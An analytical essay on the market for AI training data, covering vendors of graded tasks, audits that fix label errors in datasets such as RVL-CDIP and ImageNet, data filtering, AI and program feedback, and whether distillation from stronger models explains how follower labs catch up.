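It is still uncertain whether purchased data has helped Chinese labs much. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge "played a huge part" in improving the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but give no measurement. Mercor reported in September that its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to further train Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on a single try rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, tasks like these would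 cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Mercor was advertising its services, and the model still failed nearly three-quarters of the test tasks, but a newcomer could afford the same purchase.

### What a shared supplier does to a lead

If a lab buys 1,000 legal tasks that are for sale to any customer, a rival can get the same tasks as soon as it signs a contract. The first lab can pay several times as much for exclusive rights, but the vendor keeps what it learned while making the tasks, including which rubrics reviewers could agree on, which loopholes models found, and which lawyers were good. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, Foody writes that what the company learns from AI labs and from other businesses "makes us better" for both. A leading lab is therefore partly paying to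 improve its competitors' supplier.

Forbes also found standardised datasets on sale to several buyers, and suggested that these may save Chinese labs time testing training approaches. But by the time a vendor has turned one lab's request into a standard product, that lab's models may already pass most of the tasks. So shared suppliers probably shorten a follower's delay and rarely remove it. The lab that made the request also keeps its own test results, which show where its model fails and therefore what to order next.

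### Commodity or bottleneck

Lambert argued in 2024 that labelling companies had a weak business. Vendors seemed similar to him and contractors could move between them, so he thought any rise in prices would go mostly to the contractors, and margins would stay far below the 50-plus percent that Nvidia earns on chips. He also said that models were taking over the simple work and that large labs had reasons to hire annotators directly. He expected labs to buy more chips instead of data whenever they could. The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo wrote more recently that such start-ups "seem to lack any sort of long-term defensible moat". Many labs also want them to lack one. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and is often a start-up's first customer, and Kourabi and Patel think it is deliberately creating enough competition to drive prices down.

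Dagher considers the same market a bottleneck. He cites a count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of it, and argues that years of working with labs have given them knowledge that others can't easily replace. Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, spend five to ten days building simulated firms for one recent set of tests. Bad tasks can make a model worse, so a lab can't choose a seller on price alone. A founder quoted by Barber and Denain called keeping up quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck".

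That founder added that finding the experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Dagher quotes the remark to support his case, though it suggests that people who can run such projects are scarce, rather than expertise itself.

Rising revenue doesn't show which of the two views is right, because sales of a commodity also grow when demand does. Margins and the ease of switching are better evidence. Mercor's margin rose while its sales grew several-fold, as it would if good vendors were in short supply. But its margin of a third is still low, and the 46% it expects next year is only a forecast. Switching seems easy, since labs replaced Scale quickly and Handshake and AfterQuery grew fast. Investors valued AfterQuery at $300 million in April and $3.2 billion in September, according to *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an article on the Chinese site TMTPost (钛媒体). When a few firms hold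 most of the business but those firms change from year to year, none of them has much power over its customers.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. Buyers have cut their spending on labelling from time to time, according to an article on Appen in The Information. Chinese developers have also started to calculate the return on each purchase, according to 硅星人.

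Simple labels are therefore close to a commodity, and good graded tasks are scarce but not exclusive to any one developer. A newcomer with a few million dollars can hire vendors that also work for OpenAI, but will find it harder to hire people who know which tasks to order and can tell whether a delivery has improved the model, as Lambert's team at Hugging Face discovered. Labs that already have such people get more out of the same vendors.

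## Dataset maintenance as a service, and open hubs

Keeping data usable after buying or collecting it takes skilled people a long time. Much of this work is now available as software, paid services or free downloads, so a firm that has already cleaned its own collection is less protected from competitors than it might seem. A newcomer can start with data that others have cleaned and models they have trained.

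### One neglected dataset

RVL-CDIP is a public collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers released in 2015 to train software to sort documents into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and résumés. The pages come from tobacco companies' files, which lawsuits had made public. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports what seven annotators found in about two years of reviewing the collection.

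| Maintenance task | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | About 10.5% of labels are wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters |
| Removing duplicates and test questions | 35.2% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set |
| Filtering out misleading material | Codes that lawyers stamped on the pages appear on 92% of them, and a classifier that uses only the codes is right 69% of the time |
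| Updating old examples | No page is newer than 2006, and models that see only the image do 16 to 28 points worse on documents from other sources |
| Checking rights and privacy | 15,956 pages contain sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers |

The best published model matched 98.8% of the test labels. A classifier that was always right would have matched only about 90%, so the model must have learned many of the labelling mistakes. The stamped codes probably helped it do so, since the models Larson and Leach trained on the original labels relied on the codes mostly when the label was wrong.

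They also measured the effect of the mistakes by training nine models on the original labels and again on the corrected ones, then testing them on about 1,000 documents from other sources. All nine scored higher with the corrected labels, by between 1.9 and 13.8 percentage points. LayoutLMv3, a widely used document model, gained the most, going from 81.3% to 95.1%.

The audit took up to 14 person-years, which would cost far more than the $24,400 spent on relabelling ImageNet's training pictures. Larson and Leach have released the corrected labels, the list of duplicates and a version of the pages without the personal data, so nobody needs to repeat the work. Nothing comparable exists for most datasets.

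### Finding wrong labels

Most owners can't check every label by hand, so the tools try to find the likely errors for people to review. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten well-known test sets of pictures, text and sound. Their method, confident learning, compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that item. If a picture is labelled "tiger" and the model gives tiger a 3% chance and cheetah 90%, the picture goes near the top of the list of suspected errors. The method also uses the disagreements between labels and predictions for each pair of classes to estimate how many labels are wrong in total, and flags that many items.

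"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks", a 2021 paper by Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, used an algorithm to find likely label errors in ten test sets. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 pictures, so people had to check only 11% of them. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged picture and confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the set. The average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%. Northcutt and Athalye worked at Cleanlab, a company that sells tools based on this method and gives away the basic software.

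A more thorough search finds more errors. ImageNet's builders had measured their labels as 99.7% precise. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the 50,000 validation pictures from scratch, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the pictures had more than one correct label. Part of the increase comes from the annotators revising the class definitions as they worked, for example when they had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee all such questions, so one pass is never enough. Most researchers still use the 2012 labels.

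Automatic detection of wrong labels works badly when the errors follow a pattern, because a model trained on those labels learns to repeat the errors with high confidence. Many of RVL-CDIP's errors are on the boundary between letters and memos, and confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the dataset's wrong labels. Language models that judge labels directly also miss many errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of difficult picture tests, reports that its model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a person found.

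Models and experts maintain datasets better together than alone. MedCalc-Bench is a public dataset that asks models to compute medical risk scores from patients' notes, and its builders had GPT-4 extract the facts behind the reference answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, ran five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on each question without showing them the original answer, and accepted a new answer only if at least four copies agreed. Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers matched the new ones in 74% of cases and the originals in 20%. Across the whole test set, Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to compute from the notes.

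They then trained one copy of a model by reinforcement learning on the old answers and another on the new ones. The copy trained on the new answers scored 13.5 points higher on the physicians' cases. Software had done the sorting first, so a modest amount of expert time was enough to check a correction that made a large difference to training.

Wrong labels can also mislead a firm choosing between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels left the ranking of models unchanged, but more recent audits found large shifts. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 systems that turn questions into database queries, before and after correcting part of a standard test. Systems moved by up to nine places, and one rose from 14th to 5th. Stanford University (2025) describes a test that marked "5 dollars" wrong because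 its answer key said "$5". It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers revised a test. The researchers' paper, *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), describes a method that finds questions unusually many models get wrong and has a language model review them before experts do. In nine tests, the experts found that up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

### Labelling rules written as code

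Programmers can replace some hand labelling with rules. In *Snorkel*, the research behind the company Snorkel AI, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) asked experts to write short functions that guess a label. Each function may often be wrong, so the system estimates how reliable each one is and combines their votes.

Suppose a developer wants to find the questions about sick pets in a million chatbot messages. One rule votes yes if the message mentions a vet, another if it names an animal and a symptom, and another if it names a pet medicine. Otherwise they vote no. Suppose they are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three rules are right or if exactly two are:

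0.42 + 0.18 + 0.14 + 0.105 = 0.845

The majority vote is right 84.5% of the time, which beats every single rule. But if the vet rule were right 95% of the time, the majority vote would be right only 90.5% of the time, and following the vet rule alone would be better. A good system therefore gives each rule a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. The vet rule would then have a weight of 2.94 and the other two 1.10 and 0.85, so the two weaker rules could no longer outvote it.

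This requires knowing the accuracies, and the developer has no correct answers to measure them with. The rules' agreement with one another is enough. In the original example, the vet and symptom rules agree on 65% of messages, the vet and medicine rules on 62%, and the symptom and medicine rules on 60%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. If the mistakes are unrelated, each of these numbers equals the product of (2p − 1) for the two rules involved, so for the vet rule

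(2p − 1)² = 0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36,

which makes p equal to 0.8. Nobody has labelled a single message. Snorkel fits a more general model that also allows for rules with related mistakes. The combined votes then train an ordinary classifier, which can pick up signs that none of the rules mention.

In Ratner and colleagues' user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by hand labelling, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than that of models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. On other tasks, models built with Snorkel came within 3.6% on average of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

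Language models have since taken over much of the rule writing. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) warns that their rules can be brittle or too specific to work on new examples. Some developers skip the voting. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), one model proposes labels, a stronger one judges each in context, and people label only the reference set used to test the result. Rules are now cheap to write, which may be one reason Snorkel AI moved from labelling software to finished datasets.

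### Choosing which labels to buy

A firm with many unlabelled examples can save money by labelling only the most useful ones, an approach called active learning. *How to Purchase Labels?* (Huang and Pinson, 2025) applies it to a firm that wants to predict house prices. The firm knows the size and location of many houses but not their sale prices, which it can buy one by one from other companies.

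The firm should buy a label if the seller's price is no more than the expected improvement multiplied by the value of a unit of improvement to the firm. If the firm values a unit of improvement at $1,000 and a label should bring 0.004 units, it should pay up to $4. It can estimate the improvement before it sees the label. In the simple linear models that Huang and Pinson use, learning the sale price of one more house reduces the model's uncertainty by an amount that depends only on the house's features, so the price of an unusual house is more useful than the price of a common one. Alternatively, the firm can train several models and buy the labels on which they disagree most. On data about house prices and energy use, both methods needed fewer labels than buying at random.

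These methods rank items that the firm already has. They do not show that a language model can't read balance sheets, which someone has to discover first.

### Who sells the tools

*Oscar Beijbom, co-founder and CTO of Nyckel* (Kaul, 2023), an interview for the research firm Sacra, describes the market just after ChatGPT appeared. Beijbom said a team would typically use Scale for labels, Aquarium to choose which examples to label, Weights & Biases to monitor experiments, and a store that linked trained models to their data. He expected these products to merge and thought Google's cloud service Vertex AI was the closest to getting this right. Nyckel sold a similar all-in-one service to people without machine learning expertise.

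A better cloud service for extracting text can improve accuracy more than a newer model does. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so users must extract the text with other software. Larson and Leach trained the same models on text from Amazon's paid service Textract and from the free program Tesseract. Accuracy was 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with Textract, whereas successive generations of the LayoutLM model had differed by only 0.19 to 0.82 points. Anyone can pay for Textract, so the gain is not exclusive to one firm.

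### Filtering text and saving compute

The most valuable maintenance for language models may be deciding which text to leave out. FineWeb, an open dataset from Hugging Face, contains about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. Its builders found that removing duplicates within each snapshot of the web worked better than removing them across all snapshots at once. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, they made a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, in three steps:

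1. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 450,000 pages for educational value.
2. The builders trained a small, cheap model to imitate those scores.
3. The small model scored the whole collection, and the builders kept only pages above a threshold, which left less than a tenth of the text.

A model trained on 38 billion tokens of the filtered data matched one trained on 300 billion tokens of the baseline, about 7.9 times as many. Scoring and filtering took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The whole project, including experiments, took about 80,000 hours, which would cost $240,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The article compares this with a large training run of 5 million hours, which would make the project 1.6% as large.

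The article argues that developers should spend most of their compute on data. If better data makes training m times more efficient, a developer can spend up to 1 − 1/m of its original budget on data work and still break even, which is 87% when m is 7.9. But the break-even amount is not necessarily the best amount. The multiplier also comes from small training runs, and a leading lab that kept less than a tenth of its text could soon run out. Pages chosen for educational value presumably also help more with exam questions than with chat.

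FineWeb-Edu is free. Under the Chinchilla equation, a follower with an eighth of the leader's text could hardly catch up unless its tokens were eight times as useful, in which case it would match the leader. But the leader can filter its text too, so free filtering mostly lowers the cost of entry and does less to close the gap.

Firms can also pay for this work. DatologyAI cleans and selects training data for companies that build their own models. *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, by its chief executive, Morcos (2026), describes four steps: removing malformed documents and test questions, selecting and balancing the useful material, rewriting good documents in several formats, and choosing the order and proportions in which to train the model on the data.

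Morcos presents one controlled result, in which DatologyAI trained an image-and-text model on a public dataset and again on its own curated version of that data, keeping everything else the same. The curated data raised the score by about 14 percentage points. He also says the curated model came within a point of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with 1/145 of the training compute, but different teams built the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

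DatologyAI's controlled evidence on compute comes from BeyondWeb, its method for rewriting web pages. According to the Hugging Face article, a model trained on 23.2 billion BeyondWeb tokens matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web data, a 7.7-fold saving. Morcos sells this service and has an incentive to quote large multipliers. The saving is about the same as that from FineWeb-Edu, which is free. The two experiments used different baselines, so they can't show which is better, but a buyer should ask how much a paid service improves on the best free dataset, rather than on raw web pages.

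Morcos's best customer example is Arcee AI, an American start-up. He says its team had never trained a model before mid-2025 and produced Trinity Large, which is competitive with leading open models, from 17 trillion tokens of curated public data. The total cost, including salaries, repeated runs and several models, was under $20 million. According to the Hugging Face article, models had written or rewritten almost half of the 17 trillion tokens, and generating that text took more than a million chip-hours. So outside curators can supply much of the skill, but a newcomer still needs a lot of compute.

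### What open hubs supply

Hugging Face is the largest open hub for AI. By late 2025 it held more than two million models and about half a million datasets, though many differ only slightly from one another. GitHub plays a similar role for software. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay hosted on Hugging Face, counts 28 million public repositories of code, with more than a billion saved changes a year. It argues that models learned to program quickly because so much of this work was public.

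Hubs also make it more likely that a file will still be available in five years. Larson and Leach looked for the trained models behind 34 papers that had reported scores on RVL-CDIP. Twenty of the papers had released none, and only five had released the finished classifier. Two of those five were still on Hugging Face, and another was on a server that blocked access. Nobody can rescore the missing models against the corrected labels.

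Training environments also have a hub. Prime Intellect, an American start-up that rents out computing power, opened its Environments Hub in August 2025. Developers publish a task, its grader and the surrounding software there as a package, which anyone can install and train on. In November 2025 the company released INTELLECT-3, a Z.ai base model that it trained further with environments from the hub. Prime Intellect earns money when people train models, so free environments help its main business.

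Public tasks could save a newcomer a lot of money. Buying 21,336 software repair tasks, the number in SWE-rebench, would cost about $4.3 million at $200 each, the low end of what vendors charge. But every rival can download the same tasks, and strong models may already pass many of them.

The most valuable free downloads are probably the pretrained models, because pretraining uses so much text and compute. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them widely. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on November 20, 2026 that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairs consider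 this a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

If Congress followed that advice, American firms with government customers would lose some of the best free starting points. Other firms could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated, so they would still depend on Chinese developers to keep releasing new ones.

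### How many labels a pretrained model saves

A pretrained model already recognises general patterns, such as textures in pictures or the shape of a heartbeat, so labels only have to connect those patterns to the categories a user cares about. Beijbom told Kaul that a developer used to need 10,000 labelled examples and now needs 100, which customers could label themselves in an hour. Nyckel's business depended on this being true, and the interview includes no experimental evidence for it.

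Controlled comparisons find smaller savings in labels. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight pretrained models for reading electrocardiograms (heart traces) with models trained from scratch. It reports that pretraining reduced the labels needed by a factor of 3.3 to 9, but those are the best cases for the three strongest models. Those three needed 11% to 62% as many labels to match a model trained from scratch on 250 to 1,000 labels, so the factor could be as low as 1.6. On the most common task, interpreting adults' heart traces, four of the other pretrained models generally did no better than training from scratch.

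*Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) reports a test of models that outline cracks in images of the rock around boreholes. Meta's DINOv3, a general-purpose image model that anyone can download, did better with 40 labelled images than the best model trained from scratch did with 80. Its advantage shrank or disappeared on some tasks when there were very few labels.

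The number of labels a developer needs varies widely with the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on 30 specialised tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. On some tasks the model improved almost immediately with 50 examples, while on others it barely improved at first and needed thousands. The model's score before fine-tuning did not predict which tasks would need more examples.

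Je and Raffel then found a way to predict the number from 32 labelled examples that the model is unsure about. They calculate the direction in which training on each example would change the model's parameters. If the directions are similar, training on one example also helps the model with the others, so the task needs few labels, but if they conflict, it needs many more. The prediction was off by 8.6% on average and typically saved hundreds of labels per task.

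Beijbom's 100 labels may be enough for simple sorting jobs but are far too few for others. Beijbom also expected the labelling business to grow more slowly as pretrained models improved. Labelling companies have instead grown much faster since then, mostly by selling the difficult work that pretrained models can't yet do.

### What is still hard to get

Nobody is responsible for fixing open datasets. Larson and Leach say that when a dataset's creators skip quality checks, the work falls to the community, which generally won't do it. A firm that cleans its private copy will therefore have better data than a rival that downloads the original, until somebody publishes a correction. This advantage is small for popular datasets and larger in specialised fields, where few outsiders would bother to check.

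Rights problems are harder to fix. The people whose Social Security numbers are in RVL-CDIP never agreed to be in a training set, and copies of the original still circulate. Larson and Leach replaced the personal details with invented ones without changing any of a classifier's predictions on 445 résumés, but each user has to know that the safe version exists and switch to it. A firm that downloads data from a hub usually has to check for itself whether the uploader had the right to share it.

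Some of the most useful pretraining data is never shared on a hub. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud detector that the payments company Ant International pretrained mainly on its own transaction records. On two groups of merchants, the pretrained model with a quarter of the fraud labels outperformed the same design trained from scratch with all of them. A newcomer could copy the method but not the records, and even leaked records would soon be out of date because fraudsters keep changing their tactics.

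Other data doesn't exist yet. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that scientific papers record results but rarely the failed experiments and discussions behind them, so models have little data on how research is done. It concludes that the remaining gaps in AI capability are where data is sparse, private or impossible to verify.

A developer also has to work out which gaps matter for its own model. Public tests are an unreliable guide if many of their answers are wrong. According to the essay, large labs probably have private tests based on what their users ask. A newcomer can write its own tests, and Morcos recommends trying out data on small runs that use 50 to 100 times less compute than the final run. The newcomer still needs people who can judge the results.

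## Labels written by models, and copying through model outputs

Developers can now cut labelling costs by replacing some human labels with a model's comparisons of answers, a program's checks, or answers written by a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's answers also lets a follower learn from the leader's product, so labels the leader paid for can help its rivals.

### Models as judges

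In preference training with AI feedback, a model rather than a person judges which of two answers is better. People first write criteria for a good answer. The developer's model then writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model uses the criteria to pick one. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so careful developers ask twice with the order swapped and average the results. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, as it would on human ones.

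Anthropic used the method in 2022 for *Constitutional AI*. A short list of written principles replaced human labels about harmfulness, though people still judged which answers were helpful. Google researchers compared the two kinds of label in *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). They trained one model to summarise Reddit posts using human preferences and another using a model's preferences. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 73% of the time, and the second model's 71% of the time. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each model's half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs about 67 cents and a model's about 6 cents, so 100,000 comparisons would cost roughly $67,000 with human labels and $6,000 with a model's.

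Almost anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post, though. A model that can't value a company is unlikely to judge well between two valuations unless an expert has told it what to look for. This is one reason labs still buy rubrics from labelling companies. AI feedback has moved much of the human work from judging each answer to writing rubrics, but people still have to check a sample of the model's judgments against human ones.

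### Programs as judges

For some tasks a program can check a model's output, by running tests on code or comparing the final number in a maths answer with the known result. A proof checker such as Lean needs no answer key. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

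In January 2025 DeepSeek reported an experiment that relied almost entirely on such checks. It applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using maths, coding and other problems with checkable answers and no human-written solutions. Accuracy on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek later put the cost of chip time for this experiment and for DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed, at about $294,000. That excludes staff and the pretrained model, which cost far more.

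In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data. A lab spends compute on attempts until the checker finds good ones to train on, so the cost of each example depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. At the length and price per attempt that Erdil and colleagues used, one attempt costs $7.50:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average attempts per success | Cost per success |
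|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $15 |
| 2% | 50 | $375 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $7,500 |

Even if a lab's own costs are lower, at some point it becomes cheaper to pay an expert for a worked example than to wait for the model to produce one by chance. Patel thinks this is why labs need examples from at least hundreds of human experts for each skill, in every field where they want a model to be competent.

### Answers from a stronger model

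A developer can get labels from a better model instead of hiring an expert. This is called distillation, and it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model. The developer collects prompts, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model, throws out bad answers, and trains its own "student" model to predict the rest token by token.

The original distillation technique, from 2015, trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the one token the teacher chose. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that a competitor usually can't do this with a commercial model, because the public interface doesn't provide the probabilities it needs. He also says "synthetic data" would be a better name for what most people now call distillation.

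Labs routinely distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists shrinking big models into small ones, merging several specialists that a lab trained by reinforcement learning, and having a model learn from a better-informed version of itself. The dispute is about training on somebody else's model without permission.

Stanford's Alpaca showed in March 2023 how cheaply a model could be trained on another model's outputs. The team started from 175 example tasks that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and had one of OpenAI's InstructGPT-style models produce 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500, or about a cent each. They then fine-tuned Meta's smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on the results for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the students on the project preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the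 OpenAI model's 89 times.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such models more closely later that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the outputs about as highly as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge, coding and maths, the fine-tuned models were hardly any closer to ChatGPT than the base models. Increasing the data from 25 million to 150 million tokens made essentially no difference to the 13-billion-parameter model's scores. Imitation made the answers sound confident and well organised, which raters favour in quick comparisons, but the answers were often factually wrong.

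This result weakens any lasting advantage for whoever paid for the original labels, because much of the early human feedback went toward teaching style. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* points out that every major lab has copied ChatGPT's friendly assistant manner. Some may have done so by accident, since people post ChatGPT's answers across the web, which ends up in pretraining data. The article says ChatGPT's existence made a second ChatGPT easier to build, unlike Facebook, whose existence makes a competing copy harder to build.

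### What reasoning traces transfer

By 2025 student models could learn more than style from teacher models, mostly because the teachers had started to write out long chains of reasoning. These show each step towards an answer, so a student can learn the steps as well as the answer. The open base models were also much better than those Gudibande and colleagues had used.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 59,000 questions down to 1,000 and collected a reasoning trace for each from one of Google's Gemini models. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $21 at $3 an hour. The model's score on 30 AIME problems rose from 27% to 57%, or to 50% without a technique that makes the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop. The starting model could already solve 84%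 of problems on a large test of competition maths, so the 1,000 examples probably taught it to use abilities that it mostly had.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, to train a family of smaller open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the total at around 4 billion tokens and compares the scores. GPQA, in the last column, is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

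| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning with checkers and no teacher. It scored 47% on AIME, against 73% for the distilled version, so for a model of that size, training on a stronger model's traces worked better than reinforcement learning.

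*The Distillation Game* (2026) helps to separate what a student model learns from what it already knew. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on output traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training and between 52% and 55% afterwards, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score to only 3.4%. On the harder MATH test, the student's score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16% with traces, and to 11% with questions and answers alone.

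The first set of gains is very large partly because the base model scored below 1%, which suggests that it was mostly failing to respond in the expected form. Meta's instruction-trained version of the same model solves roughly three-quarters of GSM8K problems when the prompt includes worked examples. The student trained by frontier teachers therefore still scored lower than a model given ordinary post-training, and on harder problems the teachers' reasoning added at most five points.

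*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) gives a more precise account of the ceiling. It studies on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an attempt and the teacher then supplies its own probabilities for each token. The paper compares how often a single attempt succeeds with how often at least one of many attempts does. A student that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has a 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Distillation might raise its success rate on a single attempt to nearly 83%, but if the student never solves the problem, there are no correct solutions for distillation to make more frequent.

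Across all 27 groups of results, the distilled student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below what the same student could achieve in many attempts before training. The gains came from problems it could already solve some of the time. In two of the comparisons, the student lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained, 11 against 3 and 22 against 9. Smaller students stayed further below their teachers. These are small models and the method needs closer access to the teacher than a rival normally has, so a large lab's experience may differ. But the result fits well with *s1* and Gudibande and colleagues' older finding: a teacher mostly makes a student reliable at what its pretraining has put within reach.

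### Does copied data explain why followers catch up?

Patel makes the most ambitious claim about copying. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and he argues that this is because of data:

1. Progress comes mainly from more and better data, along with the compute needed to produce it.
2. A rival can easily extract that data from a public model by distillation.
3. A rival can't extract training tricks, settings or small improvements in model design that way.
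4. So if tricks drove progress, catching up would be harder than it has been.

The claim about data has good support, since labs pay for specialised examples in one occupation after another and models improve at what they have practised. However, Patel counts the successful attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning as data, and producing those mostly takes compute. Epoch AI, looking at the same companies, concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. The two views are partly compatible, because a follower that copies the trace of a successful attempt saves the compute that went into finding it. Training methods matter too, at least by Moonshot's account. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that an executive at the Chinese developer said a new training algorithm gets from 20 trillion tokens what would otherwise take 40 trillion.

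It is less clear that the data is easy to extract. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that distillation helps mainly in supervised fine-tuning and mid-training, where labs use around a million prompts with good answers. Finding the prompts is often the hardest part, and the teacher model doesn't supply them unless asked. A long stretch of reinforcement learning follows, in which the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts is most of the cost. Lambert also doubts that a stronger teacher is always better, because open projects have often found that a smaller, unexpected model works best.

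A researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which itself distils from other models, largely agrees. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls distilled data "cold-start data" and attributes the major advances to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. It says labs prefer models to human experts because models are vastly cheaper and provide much of the same quality.

Lambert may understate what a follower can take. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Z.ai used Claude models to score and filter training data and to write tasks, solutions and tests. If so, a teacher model can also supply some of the material for reinforcement learning, though the student must still make its own attempts at the tasks.

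The weakest part of the argument is the claim that methods stay with whoever invented them. Rivals can't copy them from a model's answers, but researchers publish, gossip and change jobs, and rivals can learn where to look just from hearing that something works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. Quick catch-up is therefore to be expected whether data or methods leak.

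Copying methods also has limits. Leaders can read followers' papers, so they get some of the benefit back. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying gave them all the answers.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a follower get several times more out of its compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. Epoch acknowledges that its evidence is patchy. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation. It beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though other improvements probably contributed. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came too late for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs. If so, the quality of those two models did not come from copying the strongest model on the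 market.

Patel is probably right that cheap access to other models' outputs helps followers a great deal. But he hasn't shown that it explains most of their speed, because published methods and staff moving between companies would also help them catch up quickly.

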